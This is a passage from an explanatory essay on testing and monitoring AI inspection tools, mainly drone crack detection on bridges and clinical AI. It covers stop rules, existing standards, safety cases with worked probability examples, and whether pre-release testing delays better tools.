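**Stop rules** set out in advance which results will suspend the program and who decides. For example, an agency could add test panels with 50 known cracks to what its drone photographs each month, and stop using the program if it misses six or more. If the true sensitivity is 95%, the agency would stop by mistake in about 4% of months, giving a 37% chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year. If the agency instead suspended the program after the first failure and withdrew it only if it also failed on a second set of 50, the chance of a mistaken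 withdrawal in a year would be under 2%. If sensitivity fell to 80%, this rule would still lead to withdrawal about 91% of the time. The panels need new photographs each month because stored images would not reveal a fault in the camera.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or is managed after development. They concluded that monitoring was more useful when linked to a way of correcting problems.

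### What existing standards require

Three of the four main documents cover medicine. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten short principles. STARD-AI (2025) is a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. BS 30440 (2023), a British standard, covers healthcare AI from the first idea through validation and deployment to monitoring. The fourth document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), applies to many industries and discusses AI in systems whose failure could injure people. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, but a related specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to.

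| Step | What the documents offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The medical documents ask developers to define or report it | A matching rule for bridge software |
| External test | The principles ask for separate, representative test data, and STARD-AI asks researchers to describe the data | How many cases, hospitals or structures are enough |
| Silent trial | No detailed procedure | How to run one and what result is good enough |
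| People with the system | The principles ask developers to consider how people and software perform together | How to test people when the output is wrong |
| Limited release | BS 30440 covers deployment | How many sites to start with and when to add more |
| Monitoring | The principles and BS 30440 ask for it | When to stop, and what to do if the truth never arrives |

Other guidance has similar gaps. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) compared 46 documents and found that only 11.4% called for validation suited to the intended use, including separate external data and attention to study design, and only 24.4% addressed human oversight. For structures, the blind trials in nuclear qualification are the closest existing model for an external test, but bridge owners are not required to use them.

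### A safety case for a bridge program

A safety case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways already use them. Suppose an agency wants to send inspectors only to places that the crack program flags. Its main claim might be that this finds at least as many dangerous cracks as the present inspection. That depends on several smaller claims:

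| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone photographs all the concrete in enough detail | Flight records and test panels | Gaps in coverage or blurred panels |
| The program flags the cracks | External test on separate bridges | Too many misses, after allowing for clustering |
| Inspectors recognise a correct flag | Trial with working inspectors | Inspectors dismissing real cracks |
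| Someone acts on each finding | Repair and inspection records | Findings with no follow-up |

Suppose the success rates for these four steps are 98%, 95%, 95% and 98%. If the failures are independent, the whole process deals with only 87% of the cracks, even though the program finds 95% of those in its images. The agency has to compare that 87% with the rate its present inspections achieve on similar bridges. At Memphis, the drone video included the crack, but nobody was assigned to look for it. A review of the first and last claims might have exposed that gap.

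A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe. An agency should therefore pay someone independent to look for evidence against each claim in a safety case.

### Does testing delay better tools?

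These tests are meant to find out whether a tool is better than present practice, so developers who object that testing keeps people waiting for a better tool are assuming the result. Delay still has a downside, especially where the alternative is no inspection or no doctor.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 70% chance that a program would help it find ten more dangerous cracks a year. It also sees a 30% chance that inspectors would come to rely on the program and find 20 fewer. The average results over five years would be:

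| Policy | Extra cracks found |
|---|---|
| Release now, and never discover any harm | 5 |
| Test for a year, then release only if it helps | 28 |
| Release now, and discover any harm within a year | 29 |

The objection is right if monitoring would quickly reveal harm, although in this example the year of testing leads to only one more missed crack on average. If the harm would stay hidden, skipping the test leads to 23 more. Missed cracks and cancers often go undiscovered for years, which is a good reason to test first.

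The amount of testing should also depend on what the program replaces. If it only adds flags to an otherwise unchanged inspection, an agency could reasonably begin a limited release after a small external test, while checking whether inspectors search less carefully. A program that decides which concrete or mammograms no person will examine needs all six steps.
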